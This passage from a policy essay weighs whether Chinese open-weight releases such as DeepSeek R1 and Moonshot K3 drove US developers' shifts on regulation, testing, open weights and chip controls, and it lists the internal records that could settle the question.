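The developers' requests to governments changed much more. In March 2025 OpenAI cited Chinese competition as a reason to override state laws on AI. On 21 July 2026, five days after Moonshot unveiled K3, it endorsed a Massachusetts bill on the safety of frontier models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that Anthropic had endorsed a stronger version weeks before, which required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months and let the state's attorney general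 sue companies that did not comply. An OpenAI spokesperson said Chinese advances "reinforce the need for a coherent national framework" for evaluating new models and managing their risks.

David Sacks, Trump's adviser, drew the opposite lesson from K3 and treated it as an argument against regulation. He warned against "bureaucratic controls fueled by hysteria, fear, and companies seeking regulatory capture", according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026).

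K3 also revived the dispute over open weights. Some US officials were considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, and Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies signed a letter urging the government not to restrict the technology. OpenAI and Google at first held back, then signed (Axios (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*). OpenAI was still divided on the question, as it had been in January 2025. Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, had just written that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism" (Krywko (2026), in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*).

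Anthropic did not sign. In a statement on 27 July, Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban. He argued that a ban would protect Anthropic from competitors but do little against attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He asked instead for tighter chip controls, a crackdown on large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He had wanted chip controls before R1 and compulsory tests before K3, so neither release explains these views.

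The proposals to slow AI development, from the employees' letter of 28 July to Amodei's plan in November, all came after K3. If a close Chinese rival were enough to make developers oppose regulation, K3 should have had at least as strong an effect as R1.

The comparison with 2025 is complicated by other changes. By July 2026 models were much better at hacking, which gave developers a new reason to want rules. OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to sell shares to the public, and the government had shown that it would intervene by having Fable and Mythos withdrawn in June (The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026)). Chinese competition may have pushed developers towards fewer rules in both years but met stronger opposing pressure in 2026.

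The table applies the three checks to the main changes that followed R1.

| Change after R1 | Plan or precedent before R1? | Did the company cite R1 or China? | Similar response to V4 or K3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's promise of earlier releases | None known | Yes | None known |
| Free access to o3-mini | None known | No | Yes, price cuts after K3 |
| OpenAI's move towards open weights | Unclear | Not in Altman's first remark | Partly, it signed the letter after K3 |
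| Competitor clauses at Google and OpenAI | Yes, at Anthropic | OpenAI cited more frontier developers in general | None known |
| Tighter internal security at OpenAI | Yes, already under way | Only according to a press report | Partly, stronger defences against distillation |
| Anthropic's call for chip controls | Yes | Yes | Yes, after K3 |
| OpenAI's request for relief from state laws | Yes | Yes | No, it endorsed a state bill after K3 |

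### A cause or a convenient reason?

OpenAI's conduct is the best evidence that R1 mattered greatly. Altman's promise of earlier releases, the offer of free access and the remark about open weights all came within eleven days of R1's release, and the new government had not asked for any of them. R1 could also have mattered by speeding up changes that had already begun, since a security programme that finishes a year early might prevent a theft.

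On this view, the calm after V4 is evidence of R1's influence, because companies that have learned to expect strong Chinese models will not panic at the next one. The essay *Moonshot's Red Queen* argued that after K3, developers and governments had to decide how to act if they expect a new capability to be public within two months. They had already faced a version of that question about reasoning models after R1.

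The argument that R1 only gave developers a reason for changes they would have made anyway is stronger for the decisions closest to safety. Competitor clauses, rushed testing and requests for lighter rules all had precedents before R1, and the Paris deadline explains the timing of Google's and Meta's frameworks. Later, K3 came about as close to the best American models as R1 had, but this time OpenAI endorsed a safety bill. The change in political mood and the growing danger of the models might explain the different response, but the size of the Chinese threat cannot.

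Both accounts are probably right about different decisions. R1 was likely one reason OpenAI promised to move faster and made o3-mini available for free, and it probably sped up the company's security work. The evidence that R1 weakened testing or safety frameworks is much poorer, because those changes have other good explanations.

### Records that would help

The developers' internal records from around 20 January 2025 could settle much of this:

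- OpenAI's release calendars would show whether it had planned to launch Deep Research later than 2 February.
- Its testing plans for o3 would show how many days it had meant to give testers before R1 appeared.
- Dated drafts of the safety frameworks would show when Google and OpenAI first wrote their competitor clauses. R1 cannot have caused a clause that was already in a draft from December 2024.
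- Discussions of o3-mini's price would show whether OpenAI lowered it, or added free access, after seeing R1.

Even these records would leave some doubt, because DeepSeek had released V3 in December and a developer making plans in early January might already have taken the company into account.

Comparing products could help with that problem. R1 competed with OpenAI's reasoning models but not with its video generator, Sora. If DeepSeek was the reason for shorter testing, OpenAI should have cut testing time much more for its reasoning models than for Sora. If it cut both by about the same amount, the more likely cause is a general rush to release products.
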